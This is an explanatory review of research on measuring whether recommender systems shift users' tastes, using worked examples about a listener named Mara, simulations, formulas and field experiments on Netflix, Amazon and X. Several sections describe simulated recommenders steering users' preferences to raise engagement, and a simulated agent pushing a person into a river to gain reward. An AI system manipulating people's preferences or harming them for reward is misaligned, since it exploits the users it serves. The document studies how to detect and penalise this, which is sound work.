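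In the other world, Mara has no preference between kinds of jazz, and the app offers her a random mix all year. At first she plays 40 percent of the mix. Hearing so much jazz makes her like it more, and by December she plays 56 percent.

The app labels tracks only as "jazz" or "other", and in both worlds its log contains these numbers:

| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Jazz tracks offered | 125 | 125 |
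| Jazz tracks played | 50 | 70 |
| Other tracks offered | 125 | 75 |
| Other tracks played | 50 | 30 |

The share of jazz offers that Mara played rose from 40 to 56 percent, so she didn't play more jazz just because the app offered more of it. But this share rose in both worlds, and in the one where her taste is fixed, it rose because the app got better at picking jazz for her (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56).

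More detailed labels would help by letting a researcher compare trios with trios. But the same problem can recur within trios if the app learns which pianists she likes. Ranking models also use numerical descriptions of items, which can capture differences that nobody has labelled.

Random exposure at two dates helps more. Suppose the app reserves 100 offers in January and 100 in December for jazz drawn at random from the same catalogue, half of it trios. Mara would play about 40 tracks each time if her taste were fixed, but about 40 and then about 56 if it had changed. The app's skill at choosing tracks wouldn't affect the result, because the tracks are random. The result for one listener would still be uncertain, since a gap of 16 tracks is only a little over twice its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. She would also be offered a lot of free jazz she doesn't want.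 With thousands of listeners, each would need to hear only a few random tracks.

Comparing a listener's tastes at two dates cannot show whether the app changed them, because something else may have, such as a new partner who plays the saxophone. To attribute the change to the app, a researcher would have to randomise what people hear between the two dates or simulate how their tastes would have developed under a different recommender.

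### Learning a taste and acquiring one

Even if the app did cause the change, Mara may have discovered a liking she already had or acquired a new one. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, use a notation that makes the difference clear. They split the value V that an item has for a user into a part P that the user knows about and a part Q that the user doesn't:

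$$V = P + Q$$

If Mara discovers that she already likes jazz, her expected enjoyment of it (P) rises while her actual enjoyment (V) stays the same. If she acquires the taste, V itself rises. She chooses music by what she expects to enjoy, so her plays can be identical in both cases.

A recommendation can raise P even before she has heard any of the music. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) point out that recommendations make people aware of a title and also give them information about whether they will like it. They cite an experiment on the film site MovieLens in which both effects mattered. So some of what looks like a new taste may be trust in recommendations with labels like "Top Picks for You".

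The timing of a change in listening is only weak evidence of whether a listener is learning what she already likes or acquiring a new taste. Learning should level off once she has heard enough to know what she likes, while an acquired taste might keep growing with exposure. But some people take years to find out what they like, and acquired tastes level off too. A researcher could ask the listener, but she may not know which of the two happened.

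The distinction doesn't settle a charge of manipulation, since a person can also discover a disposition to gamble.

### Algorithmic confounding

The music log is ambiguous because the app used Mara's earlier plays to choose what she heard. When recommendations shape the behaviour that a log records, the resulting distortion in the data is called algorithmic confounding.

Chaney and colleagues simulated recommender systems with 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, every user picked one item, favouring items that they expected to like and that were high on the recommended list. The researchers compared several recommenders with an ideal one that ranked items by their true value to each user. When they trained the recommenders only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal one, and then the difference faded. When they retrained the recommenders in every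 round, the choices kept growing more alike, with no corresponding gain in value. The users who got the least value were generally the ones whose choices had converged most.

The amount of convergence depends on how it is measured. Chaney and colleagues compared each user with the user the recommender currently represented as most similar, so retraining changed the pairs. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) instead paired users by their true preferences, which stay fixed. The two measures gave very different results about how recommenders homogenise behaviour.

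Confounded logs also distort comparisons between recommenders. A new system tested on old data tends to score well if it resembles the system that was running when the data were collected. MovieLens, for instance, recommends films by finding patterns across many users' ratings, so its widely used public datasets probably favour methods that do the same.

Weighting can undo some of the damage. In December, 90 percent of Mara's jazz offers are trios, although trios are half of the catalogue. A researcher can correct for this by counting each trio offer 5/9 times and each free-jazz offer 5 times:

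$$0.9 \times \tfrac{5}{9} \times 60\% + 0.1 \times 5 \times 20\% = 40\%$$

Weighting the logged data can recover the rate a random test would have found if a listener's taste were fixed. To do this, the researcher must know how likely the app was to offer each track, and few logs include that. Chaney and colleagues urge platforms to at least record information about the recommender in use alongside users' behaviour. In a preliminary trial, they found that weighting could make simulated users better off and their choices less alike.

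Weighting also requires that every item had some chance of appearing. If the app stops offering free jazz in February, no weighting can show whether Mara would have liked it by December, because the log records only her choices among the items she was able to see.

### Friends, outside events and departures

Many changes in taste come from friends, and these are also hard to identify from logs. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start from a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Joey's friend Ian might jump because Joey's example inspired him, which is contagion. Or the two might have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters, and the same thrill-seeking would lead each of them to jump. The tendency of similar people to become friends is called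 homophily.

If Joey jumps off a bridge, he is more likely to be a thrill-seeker. Friends tend to be alike, so his friend Ian is also more likely to be one, and to jump. Joey's behaviour therefore predicts Ian's later behaviour even if Joey has no influence on him. Shalizi and Thomas proved that when the trait behind the friendship is hidden, data on friendships and behaviour cannot separate contagion from homophily without strong further assumptions. Assuming that the relationships between variables are linear isn't enough. The researcher has to observe either the traits that affect behaviour or the traits that affect who befriends whom. One of the better studies they discuss matched users of a messaging service on 46 characteristics, but an unrecorded trait could still account for part of the contagion it found.

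Another test for influence uses one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, so Joey's past behavior should predict Ian's current behavior better than Ian's past behavior predicts Joey's. Shalizi and Thomas found the same asymmetry in a simulated network with no influence.

Recommender systems can also make one person's taste appear to follow another's. If the music app treats Mara and her friend as similar listeners, it will recommend the jazz albums he plays to her. The log would then show her taking up jazz after him, although he had never mentioned it.

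Shalizi and Thomas also allow that two friends, Ian and Joey, might both jump off the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940 because it was collapsing and jumping was safer than staying. Friends tend to share surroundings as well as traits, a problem that *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls environmental confounding. Outside events cause the same problem for a whole platform. If a hit film about a jazz drummer led people to play more jazz, a music app would recommend more of it, and listening and recommendations would rise together. Comparing listeners who got many jazz recommendations with those who got few wouldn't solve this, because the app recommends more jazz to people who already like it more.

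When users leave a service, the average taste in its logs can shift even if nobody's taste changes. Suppose 1,000 listeners each play the same number of tracks. Jazz makes up 70 percent of plays for half of them and 30 percent for the other half, so the average is 50 percent. If everyone in the second group leaves, the average rises to 70 percent. Such departures are quite likely. In the model of engagement in *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), users gradually stop visiting when recommendations regularly fall short. Researchers can avoid the error by following the same individuals, but they will have no later data for those who left. If too much jazz drove those listeners away, a study of the people who stayed will miss one of the recommender's larger effects.

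### Sudden traffic as a natural experiment

Events outside a platform sometimes vary users' exposure to recommendations almost as an experiment would. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) used such events in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* to estimate how many of the visits that came through Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought" links were caused by the links. A shopper who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat might well have searched for a hat anyway, in which case Sharma and colleagues call the click a convenience click.

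They looked for products whose page views suddenly jumped to at least five times the usual level while direct visits to the recommended products stayed fairly steady. The steadiness is essential. When the writer George Saunders appeared on television to promote a new book, interest in his older books probably rose too, so extra clicks from the new book to the old ones would prove little. If direct demand for the recommended product holds steady, the extra clicks should come from people who would not otherwise have visited it. The causal click rate is then

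$$\rho = \frac{\text{change in recommendation clicks}}{\text{change in visits to the product}}$$

In a hypothetical example, a page normally gets 100 visits and 12 recommendation clicks a day. One day it gets 1,100 visits and 42 clicks. The 1,000 extra visits brought 30 extra clicks, so the causal rate is 3 percent. At that rate, the recommendation links cause at most 3 of the 12 clicks on a normal day.

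Those proportions match the real result. Sharma and colleagues found more than 4,000 suitable jumps in nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people. The causal rate was about 3 percent, and at least 75 percent of recommendation clicks would probably have happened anyway. Recommendations accounted for about 30 percent of visits to product pages, so by this estimate they caused roughly 8 percent of all product-page visits. That agrees with a randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site, where recommendations raised page views by 5 to 9 percent.

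The method assumes that steady direct visits mean steady interest, and that people who arrive in a rush click much as other visitors do. Sharma and colleagues found some reason to doubt the second assumption, because visitors with a strong interest in the product's category were over-represented during the jumps. Popular products and ebooks were also over-represented. The links they studied were the same for every visitor, so the figure may not hold for a personalised feed.

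Like the search experiments, the method measures effects on clicks and not on tastes.

### Netflix's model of choice

Zielnicki and colleagues, most of whom worked at Netflix, had much better data. They modelled the daily choices of about two million American viewers over 35 days in 2025. In simplified form, the appeal of title j to viewer i on day t is

$$u_{ijt} = \underbrace{A_{it}B_j}_{\text{taste}} + \underbrace{\beta_j R_{ijt}}_{\text{recommendation}} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

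A describes the viewer's current tastes and B the title's characteristics, both as lists of numbers that the model learns from viewing data. R is 1 if Netflix recommended the title that day and 0 otherwise, β is the boost from a recommendation, and ε is random variation.

To estimate the boost, the researchers assume that when the recommender has the same information about two viewers, any difference in their recommendations is due to chance. This is plausible at Netflix because the system deliberately makes some recommendations at random. The assumption would fail if the recommender used information that the researchers left out. They checked the model against an experiment with eight groups of about a million viewers each, in which Netflix showed certain categories more often. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

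In the same study, a viewer who got a recommendation was much more likely to watch the title than an average viewer who didn't. About 51 percent of that gap exists because the first viewer was already more interested in the title. Another 7 percent is the effect a recommendation would have on any viewer, and 42 percent is the additional effect on the viewers the system selects. Replacing the recommender with a simple popularity ranking would reduce engagement by 12 percent.

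This separates taste from recommendation on a given day, but it does not show where the taste came from. The model calculates A from everything the viewer has watched so far, so if Netflix recommends three baking shows and Mara watches them, her estimated taste for baking goes up whether the shows changed her taste or only revealed it. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1980s, when James Heckman asked how to tell whether past choices cause later ones or a stable hidden taste causes both. Zielnicki and colleagues say they were more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating these two explanations.

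Newer measures of dependence have the same limitation. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), which reports a Netflix experiment, tracks the share of sessions in which the first thing a viewer plays comes from a recommendation. That share could rise because the recommendations came closer to viewers' tastes or because viewers' tastes came closer to the recommendations.

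### Inferring value from return visits

Other researchers have tried to extract what people value from when they come back. Session length is a poor guide. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a session may be long because the content is worth a lot to the user or because it is "moreish", meaning hard to stop consuming. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose that the two leave different traces afterwards. A moreish visit makes someone likely to return soon, but the effect fades fast, while the effect of a useful visit lasts. They write the rate at which a user returns at time t as

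$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t}\left[\alpha_1(t')\,\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + \alpha_2(t')\,\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')}\right]$$

Here μ is a constant base rate, and the sum runs over all earlier visits t′. The first term in brackets is the impulsive boost from a visit, and its size α₁ depends on how moreish the content was. The second is the boost from usefulness. The boosts decay at rates β₁ and β₂, which were 4 and 1 in most of the simulations, so after one unit of time about 2 percent of the impulsive boost remains, compared with 37 percent of the boost from usefulness.

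Agarwal and colleagues proved that enough data will separate how useful a user finds content from how moreish they find it, if the two effects fade at different rates and the content is varied enough. They tested this only on data generated from their own model, and one of the tests used about a million visits by a single simulated user. When the two effects faded at the same rate, the estimates of both were very poor.

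The proof also requires that what people see on a visit does not depend on when they came before, which is hard to reconcile with a recommender that updates after every session. The model does not cover long-term addiction, so if Mara opened the video app every night for a year out of habit, it could count her persistence as evidence of value. It also assumes that what she finds useful stays fixed. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that changes in what users find useful could confound their estimates, so the method assumes an answer to the question raised by the two jazz worlds.

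### Barrier-to-Exit

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, directly tested whether a commercial recommender had made it harder for people to change their preferences. The study used Barrier-to-Exit, a measure from Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*. Barrier-to-Exit is meant to approximate the effort a user must make before a system detects that their preferences have changed.

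Rystrøm calculated it from Amazon book ratings. For each period t, a user's score for category i is

$$c_t^i = \sum_{j} m_{tj}^i \, r_{tj}$$

where r is the number of stars the user gave book j and m, between 0 and 1, is how well the book fits the category. Each user also has an upper and a lower threshold, set two standard deviations above and below the user's recent average and then averaged over categories. A change of preference occurs when the score for a category goes above the upper threshold and later falls below the lower one. The barrier is the sum of the scores in between:

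$$\text{Barrier-to-Exit}^i = \sum_{\tau \in (t_X,\, t_Y)} c_\tau^i$$

Here t_X is when the score was above the upper threshold and t_Y is when it fell below the lower one. If Mara's score for thrillers passes the upper threshold, is 9, 7 and 4 over the next three periods, and then drops below the lower threshold, her barrier is 9 + 7 + 4 = 20. If she lost interest faster, her barrier would be smaller.

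Between 1998 and 2018 the barrier grew by about 1.8 percent a year, or 43 percent in total, after allowing for how many books people rated during each change. The trend was statistically very clear, but Rystrøm does not call it a "smoking gun".

One reason is that the sample covers only a small, selected share of raters. The data contained about 51 million ratings by 15 million people, but the analysis could include only people with more than 20 ratings and a recorded change of preference. That left just over 50,000, or about one rater in 300. People who buy books without rating them are missing. So is anyone whose interest collapsed in a single step, because the barrier is defined only if there are scores in between. The data also had very few observations from the early years, which makes the long-term trend less certain.

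The measure itself is a bigger problem. The barrier is a sum of star ratings, but Amazon's recommender probably relies more on what people browse and buy. The barrier would also rise if people became more generous raters. And the formula has no term for what Amazon recommended, so a bookshop with no recommender could show the same 43 percent rise if its customers began losing interest in genres more gradually.

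## Comparing users' preferences with what they would otherwise have been

Barrier-to-Exit cannot show how Amazon's recommender affected readers, because it does not compare their behaviour with how they would have behaved under a different recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to make that comparison before a company releases a new recommender. They use past data to simulate how users' preferences would develop under the new system and under a baseline. The difference between the two is the induced preference shift, which they penalise when training the new system.

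### Predicting tastes under a new recommender

In this method, a list of numbers u describes a user's preferences at a given time, and a list x of the same length describes each item. The item's value to the user is u · x, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If Mara's preferences are 0.8 for cooking and 0.2 for politics, a video entirely about cooking is worth 0.8 to her.

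No log contains u, so the researchers have to assume a rule that connects preferences to choices. Theirs is

$$P(\text{user picks } x) \propto s(x)\, e^{\beta\, u \cdot x}$$

where s(x) is the share of the feed devoted to items like x, and β is how consistently the user picks what they value most. If β is zero, the user picks at random from whatever is on offer.

A neural network then estimates a user's preferences at the next step from the feeds they saw and the choices they made. The rule turns this estimate into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network when the prediction gave the actual choice a low probability. Because the data record choices but not preferences, the network learns to infer the preferences that would best explain the choices.

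To test a new recommender, Carroll and colleagues let it choose the next feed for a user, draw a simulated choice from the network's prediction, add both to the user's history, and repeat. They average many runs to get a forecast. But the old recommender may already have changed these users, so they also train one network to estimate a user's initial preferences from later choices, and another to simulate forwards from those preferences under a different recommender.

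This method still has the problem of the two jazz worlds. Different preferences can produce the same choices, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, and which preferences the network infers depends heavily on the assumed rule. If x doesn't distinguish piano trios from free jazz, the network will attribute the effect of the app's improved selection to a change in Mara's taste.

### Safe shifts and the penalty

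Carroll and colleagues name some "safe shifts" in users' preferences that they trust not to be especially harmful, rather than trying to define a bad shift. They treat a large departure from these safe shifts as a reason to investigate. The crudest safe shift is for users to keep their initial preferences. The other is a "natural" shift, which ideally would be how a user's preferences would develop if they knew about all the available content and had full control over the process. Nobody has data on such a user, so the researchers substitute one whose feed is random.

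They measure the distance between the actual and the safe preferences by the value of the items the user picks:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

Here x_t is the item the user picks at step t under the recommender being tested. If Mara now values a video at 0.9 but would have valued it at 0.3 after months of a random feed, that step adds 0.6 to D.

D can be negative, so it is not a distance in the strict sense. It also does not measure loss of interest. If the app shows Mara only cooking and she stops caring about opera, that change adds nothing to D, because she never picks any opera.

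The penalised recommender maximises

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}[x_t \cdot u_t] - \nu_1 D_{\text{initial}} - \nu_2 D_{\text{random}}$$

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the two penalties. In the experiments the weights are equivalent to setting both to one third. The formula then simplifies to an equal average of three values: what the items are worth to the user as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have been with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues describe this as hedging their bets about which of the three matters.

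### A population on a circle

Testing the method requires knowing people's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues simulated a population. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and users value an item more the closer its direction is to their own. Most users start near 130°. Users tend to adopt tastes that will make them enjoy the feed they expect, an idea adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their preferences. They also choose items more consistently when their tastes are near 80°, and much more consistently near 270°. Consistent users are easier to please, so a recommender gains by moving people to 270°.

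The researchers compared a myopic recommender, which maximises only the next response, with a long-horizon one, and trained each with and without the penalties. Each shift below is the value of the users' picks under their actual preferences minus the published value of the same picks under one set of safe preferences.

| Recommender | Engagement | Shift from initial tastes | Shift from tastes under a random feed |
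|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 2.59 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

The long-horizon system moved most users' preferences into one small part of the circle. The myopic system did the same to a lesser degree, although it had no incentive to plan ahead. With a random feed, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the other way, towards 80°.

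The penalties nearly eliminated the shifts in users' preferences that the long-horizon system caused, but they also reduced its engagement by 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight. A company that reports a half-percent gain in viewing time as a success would probably consider it substantial.

These recommenders learned directly from the simulated users. On a real platform, the designers would have only the network's estimates, which were much less accurate for the unpenalised long-horizon system, the one that most needed checking. The network estimated that system's shifts at 4.30 and 3.53, when the true figures were 7.57 and 8.58. It still ranked the penalised system as safer, and a penalised system trained only on the network's simulated users did nearly as well as one trained on the "real" ones. The estimates may therefore be good enough for choosing between two recommenders,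 but they could badly mislead a regulator who set a maximum permitted shift.

The training data also made the task easier. Half of the simulated histories came from a recommender that showed an even mix of everything 80 percent of the time, so the network had trained on many feeds like the random baseline. Few commercial logs would contain similar feeds. The simulation was also designed to reward steering, so the results show that the method can detect and reduce steering, but not that steering is common.

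### One user and five baselines

In January, Mara's interest in dieting videos is 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. By July, after six months on a video app, it is 8. Suppose someone knew exactly how her interest would have developed in other circumstances.

| Compared with | Her interest there | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Mara in January | 2 | 6 |
| A random feed | 3 | 5 |
| No video apps | 4 | 4 |
| A chronological feed | 7 | 1 |
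| A rival app | 8 | 0 |

The app has caused a large shift, a small one or none, depending on the comparison. More data would not solve this baseline problem, because all five figures are correct.

If we compare Mara's preferences with what they were in January, we attribute to the app the effects of everything that happened to her in those months, including her sister's wedding and the friends who dieted for it. Comparing them with what they would have been under a chronological feed isolates the effect of the ranking, but only given the accounts she follows, and she may have found most of those through the app. On X, turning the ranked feed off did not undo the effect of turning it on. A company judged against a chronological feed could also reduce its measured shift by persuading Mara to follow more dieting accounts, because their posts would then fill her chronological feed too.

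The zero obtained by using the rival app as the baseline is the least reassuring result. If both apps maximise viewing time, they may push her interest in the same direction. If each company then used the other's app as its baseline, both could report that they had not changed her interest at all, even though it would be 4 without either app.

Each baseline suits a different question. Comparing Mara's app with a rival shows what she would gain by switching, and comparing it with a chronological feed shows roughly what a law requiring such feeds would change for her. Comparing it with no video apps shows how such apps have affected her interest in dieting. A claim that a recommender shifted preferences by some amount means little without a stated baseline.

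### Why "natural" change is not neutral

A baseline is not necessarily the right one because it is called natural. Without any apps, Mara's interest would still have doubled, partly because of magazines and advertisements whose makers also wanted her attention. A penalty based on that figure accepts their influence and treats only the app's as suspect.

A random feed has its own slant, because it reflects whatever people have uploaded. Carroll and colleagues spread the content evenly around the circle in their simulation, but creators on a real platform make what the ranking algorithm promotes, so a random sample of videos would partly reflect the ranking. The simulated users drifted to 80° with a random feed, but that position was no better than 270°.

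In their later paper on definitions, Carroll and colleagues concede that the design choices in both this method and path-specific objectives contain hidden value judgements. They ask what should follow if people would naturally have become more left-wing, more right-wing or more polarised. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, note that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people are already on a harmful path, such as addiction. If Mara had been developing an eating disorder, the method would penalise an app that drew her away from dieting, because that would be a large shift from her natural path. Kanwal and Tran therefore let the baseline vary with the setting, and suggest a human tutor as the baseline for educational software.

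Even with an agreed baseline, it is unclear which of Mara's preferences should be used to judge the result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) assigns a person a different reward function for each state their preferences might be in, so the same event can be good by one and bad by another. In January, Mara would not want the app to show her a dieting video that she enjoys in July. Kanwal and Tran describe a cautious criterion from that paper, which accepts a system only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every one of these functions. Doing nothing always passes, and in practice the criterion might often lead to that choice.

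The natural path also can't be observed, and even its average is hard to estimate. If an experiment gave some people a random feed, many of them would leave, and those who stayed might not be typical. An experiment that took away people's apps would be even harder, because Mara's friends would keep using theirs and telling her what they had seen.

### Three ways to estimate a natural path

Farquhar and colleagues need a similar estimate for their path-specific objectives, which ignore any reward gained by changing a delicate state. They call this estimate the state's natural distribution, meaning the range of ways the state would probably develop if the system took some default action.

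Ideally, designers simulate how a person's preferences would develop under a default policy they trust. If they can't simulate the whole system, they can use a rule of thumb for how preferences usually develop, such as that people slowly come to like their favourite topics even more. Failing that, they can hold preferences fixed at their current values, which is reasonable if they expect little change.

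Farquhar and colleagues tried all three estimates in a simulated news feed, with random recommendations as the trusted policy. The estimates reduced the drift in readers' interests by similar amounts, and the trusted policy worked marginally best. This is mildly encouraging for designers who can only make a rough estimate. But the test measured how far readers moved from their starting interests, so it couldn't show which estimate came closest to how those interests would have changed naturally.

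Whichever estimate designers use, the system's actions must not affect it, even indirectly, or the system will again have an incentive to change people. The chronological feed fails this test if the app suggests whom to follow.

The two methods also treat accidental shifts in preferences differently. The penalty of Carroll and colleagues applies to such shifts, but a path-specific system that raised Mara's interest in dieting by accident would not be penalised. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their method with a simulated agent that tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path is too slow and earns only 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. A path-specific agent takes the long path, unless the person has already fallen in, in which case it takes the short one.

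### A benchmark for manipulation

*Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) compares users with their initial state. Its benchmark, Mirror, first shows each simulated user every item on its own, records how likely the user is to click on it, and counts the most likely items as the user's favourites. Mirror then trains a recommender, lets the recommender interact with the same users, and checks whether they click more often but on fewer of their favourites.

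In one simulation, travellers choose between a fast, expensive journey and a slow, cheap one. Most would prefer the fast one if they saw each on its own. Adding a third option that is slower and more expensive than the cheap journey makes the cheap one look like a bargain, and more people pick it. Psychologists call this the decoy effect.

Mirror scores a list of recommendations D against an unbiased list U, which orders the same items by the user's initial preferences:

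$$\text{ManiScore} = \exp\left(\max\left\{\frac{F_U - F_D}{F_U + F_D},\, 0\right\} + \max\left\{\frac{C_D - C_U}{C_U + C_D},\, 0\right\}\right)$$

F is the share of clicks that go to favourites, and C is the click rate. A score of 1 means no manipulation. If users click on 20 percent of the items in the unbiased list, with 80 percent of those clicks on favourites, and on 30 percent of the items in the tested list, with 60 percent of those clicks on favourites, the score is about 1.41.

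For changes over several rounds, Zhu and colleagues compare a user's ranked favourites before and after:

$$\text{Preference Shift} = 1 - (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\, \frac{|L_{0,d} \cap L_{r,d}|}{d}$$

L₀,d is the user's top d items at the start and L_r,d is their top d after r rounds, so the fraction is the proportion of items the two lists share. The parameter p, between 0 and 1, sets how much the lower ranks count. The result is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have no items in common.

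In a test with a model of search users trained on real search records, a ranker that judged each item separately scored 1.12. One that considered how items affect each other scored 1.14 and got slightly more clicks. A strategy that always picked the order with the most clicks scored 1.38. Recommenders also became more manipulative as more of their training data came from a manipulative strategy.

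Carroll and colleagues object that the benchmark conflates manipulation with influence by counting any significant change in preference. The published definition is a little narrower, because the change must also increase the platform's revenue, for instance through clicks. But if an app introduces Mara to jazz, and she comes to love it and plays it every day, the definition still counts this as manipulation, because the app has changed her preferences and gained clicks. Zhu and colleagues argue that motives can be ignored because the harm is the same whatever the intention, but this assumes that the change was harmful.

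The score does not enforce the revenue condition. It adds the two terms, so a fall in clicks on favourites raises the score even if total clicks stay the same. In the search test, the trained ranker with the highest score, 1.15, got almost exactly as many clicks as the ranker with the lowest score.

Zhu and colleagues also assume that a click reflects what the user prefers at that moment, which implies that someone who falls for a decoy has changed their preferences. It is more natural to say that they made a poor choice and still want what they wanted before, in which case the score measures changes in behaviour rather than preferences.

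The benchmark's results show the baseline problem. In a test based on records from a NetEase game, a recommender trained to maximize clicks produced a Preference Shift of 0.77. The "unbiased" recommender, which always ranked items by users' initial preferences, produced 0.65. Most of the measured shift therefore occurred even with the system that was supposed to be harmless.

Some of the measured shift may not be a change in preferences. The simulated user in that test is a model that predicts clicks from a player's past clicks. Its predictions change as the record of clicks grows, and they would change even for a player with fixed tastes, because the model would have more data on that player.

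### An influence budget

Instead of a penalty, Kanwal and Tran propose a limit. If θ_t is a person's preferences at time t, π the system and π₀ the baseline, the gap between them is

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

where d is some measure of distance. The system must satisfy

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \leq B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta(t) \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t$$

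B is the influence budget for the whole period. A lasting gap uses some of it at every step, so if the steps are months, a gap of 1 point for six months uses as much as a gap of 6 points for one month. Kanwal and Tran intend the second condition to limit how fast people change, but as written it caps the size of the gap. With a cap of 2, a system could move Mara 2 points overnight. To limit speed, the condition would have to restrict how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

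The formula also averages before it measures distance. Suppose an app is equally likely to move each viewer 3 points to the political left or 3 points to the right. The average position is then the same as under the baseline, so the app uses none of its budget even though it splits the audience in two. Measuring each person's shift before averaging, as performative power does, would fix this but would require knowing how each person's preferences would have changed under the baseline.

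Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of distance open because it depends on how one represents preferences. If preferences are a list of numbers, they suggest adding up the absolute changes (the L¹ distance) or taking the square root of the sum of their squares (the Euclidean distance). Ten tastes that each change by 1 give 10 by the first measure and about 3.2 by the second, while a single taste that changes by 10 gives 10 by both. The Euclidean distance therefore gives less weight to many small changes than to one large change of the same total size.

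Preferences expressed as probabilities of choosing things can be compared using the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Wasserstein distance. Suppose a reader would always have picked moderate left-wing articles under the baseline, but one system leads her to pick only centrist articles and another only far-right ones. The Jensen–Shannon divergence depends on how much two distributions overlap, so it is at its maximum in both cases, where there is no overlap. The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far apart the categories are. If moderate left, centre, moderate right and far right are each one unit apart, the distance is 1 in the first case and 3 in the second. This makes it the better measure for political views, but somebody has to decide how far apart the views are.

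### Tests on real people

None of the studies that introduced these methods tested them on real people's preferences. Carroll et al. and Farquhar et al. used simulated users. Zhu et al. conclude that real users can be heavily manipulated, but the users in their more realistic tests were models trained on real people's clicks. Kanwal and Tran present a framework but no experiments.

A company could use its own data to check part of Carroll and colleagues' method. In the simulation, predictions of people's choices were worse when they were based on a less accurate rule for how people choose. Because a company can observe its users' choices, it could compare several rules and keep the one that predicts best. It could also test how well a model trained under one recommender predicts choices under another. Accurate predictions would still not prove that the inferred preferences were right.

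Assumptions about how preferences change need separate evidence. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, argue that models of how recommendations change preferences should have a plausible basis in psychology, and offer a method for building them. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023) examined the assumptions about preferences behind a common family of recommendation algorithms, using human participants' responses as the rewards. The paper notes that evaluations, with real users, of algorithms designed for preferences that change have depended on access to large industry platforms.

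Netflix has run an experiment close to the one needed to measure induced preference shifts. For five weeks, Zielnicki and colleagues offered each group of viewers more of one category, such as unscripted shows, but they measured viewers' choices, not their preferences. Netflix could measure a preference shift by afterwards giving every group the same recommendations and checking whether the viewers who had been offered more unscripted shows still chose more of them. The changes to the recommendations were no larger than those in Netflix's routine tests, so any lasting effect might be small, but with a million viewers in each group, even a small effect could be detectable.

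## What experiments on real feeds have found

Several research teams have gone further than Netflix by changing people's real feeds and then asking about their views. An attitude to a politician or a war is much closer to a preference than a click is, though not quite the same thing. Most of these experiments concern American politics, and their results seem to conflict. In 2020, replacing the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones had no detectable effect on people's political attitudes. In 2023, moving X users from a chronological feed to the ranked one made their views more conservative.

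### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment on X without the company's help, which they report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). X had two tabs: "Following" showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first, while "For you" ranked posts and added some from other accounts. The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and asked which tab they normally used. About 76 percent said they normally used "For you", which is X's default.

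YouGov then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, whichever they had used before, and paid them $2.50 to stay on it and return for a second survey about seven weeks later. In all, 4,965 people finished. Some had to switch feeds and others stayed where they were, which makes four groups:

| Feed before → during the experiment | People | Investigations into Trump unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment | Republican share of policy priorities |
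|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 626 | 19.6% | 33.4% | 37.8% |
| Chronological → ranked | 580 | 25.2% | 40.9% | 42.5% |
| Ranked → ranked | 1,918 | 23.4% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Ranked → chronological | 1,841 | 22.4% | 40.2% | 44.3% |

Random assignment determined who was in the first row and who was in the second, so the difference between those rows estimates the effect of switching the algorithm on. Likewise, the difference between the last two rows estimates the effect of switching it off. The group that used the chronological feed throughout stands out.

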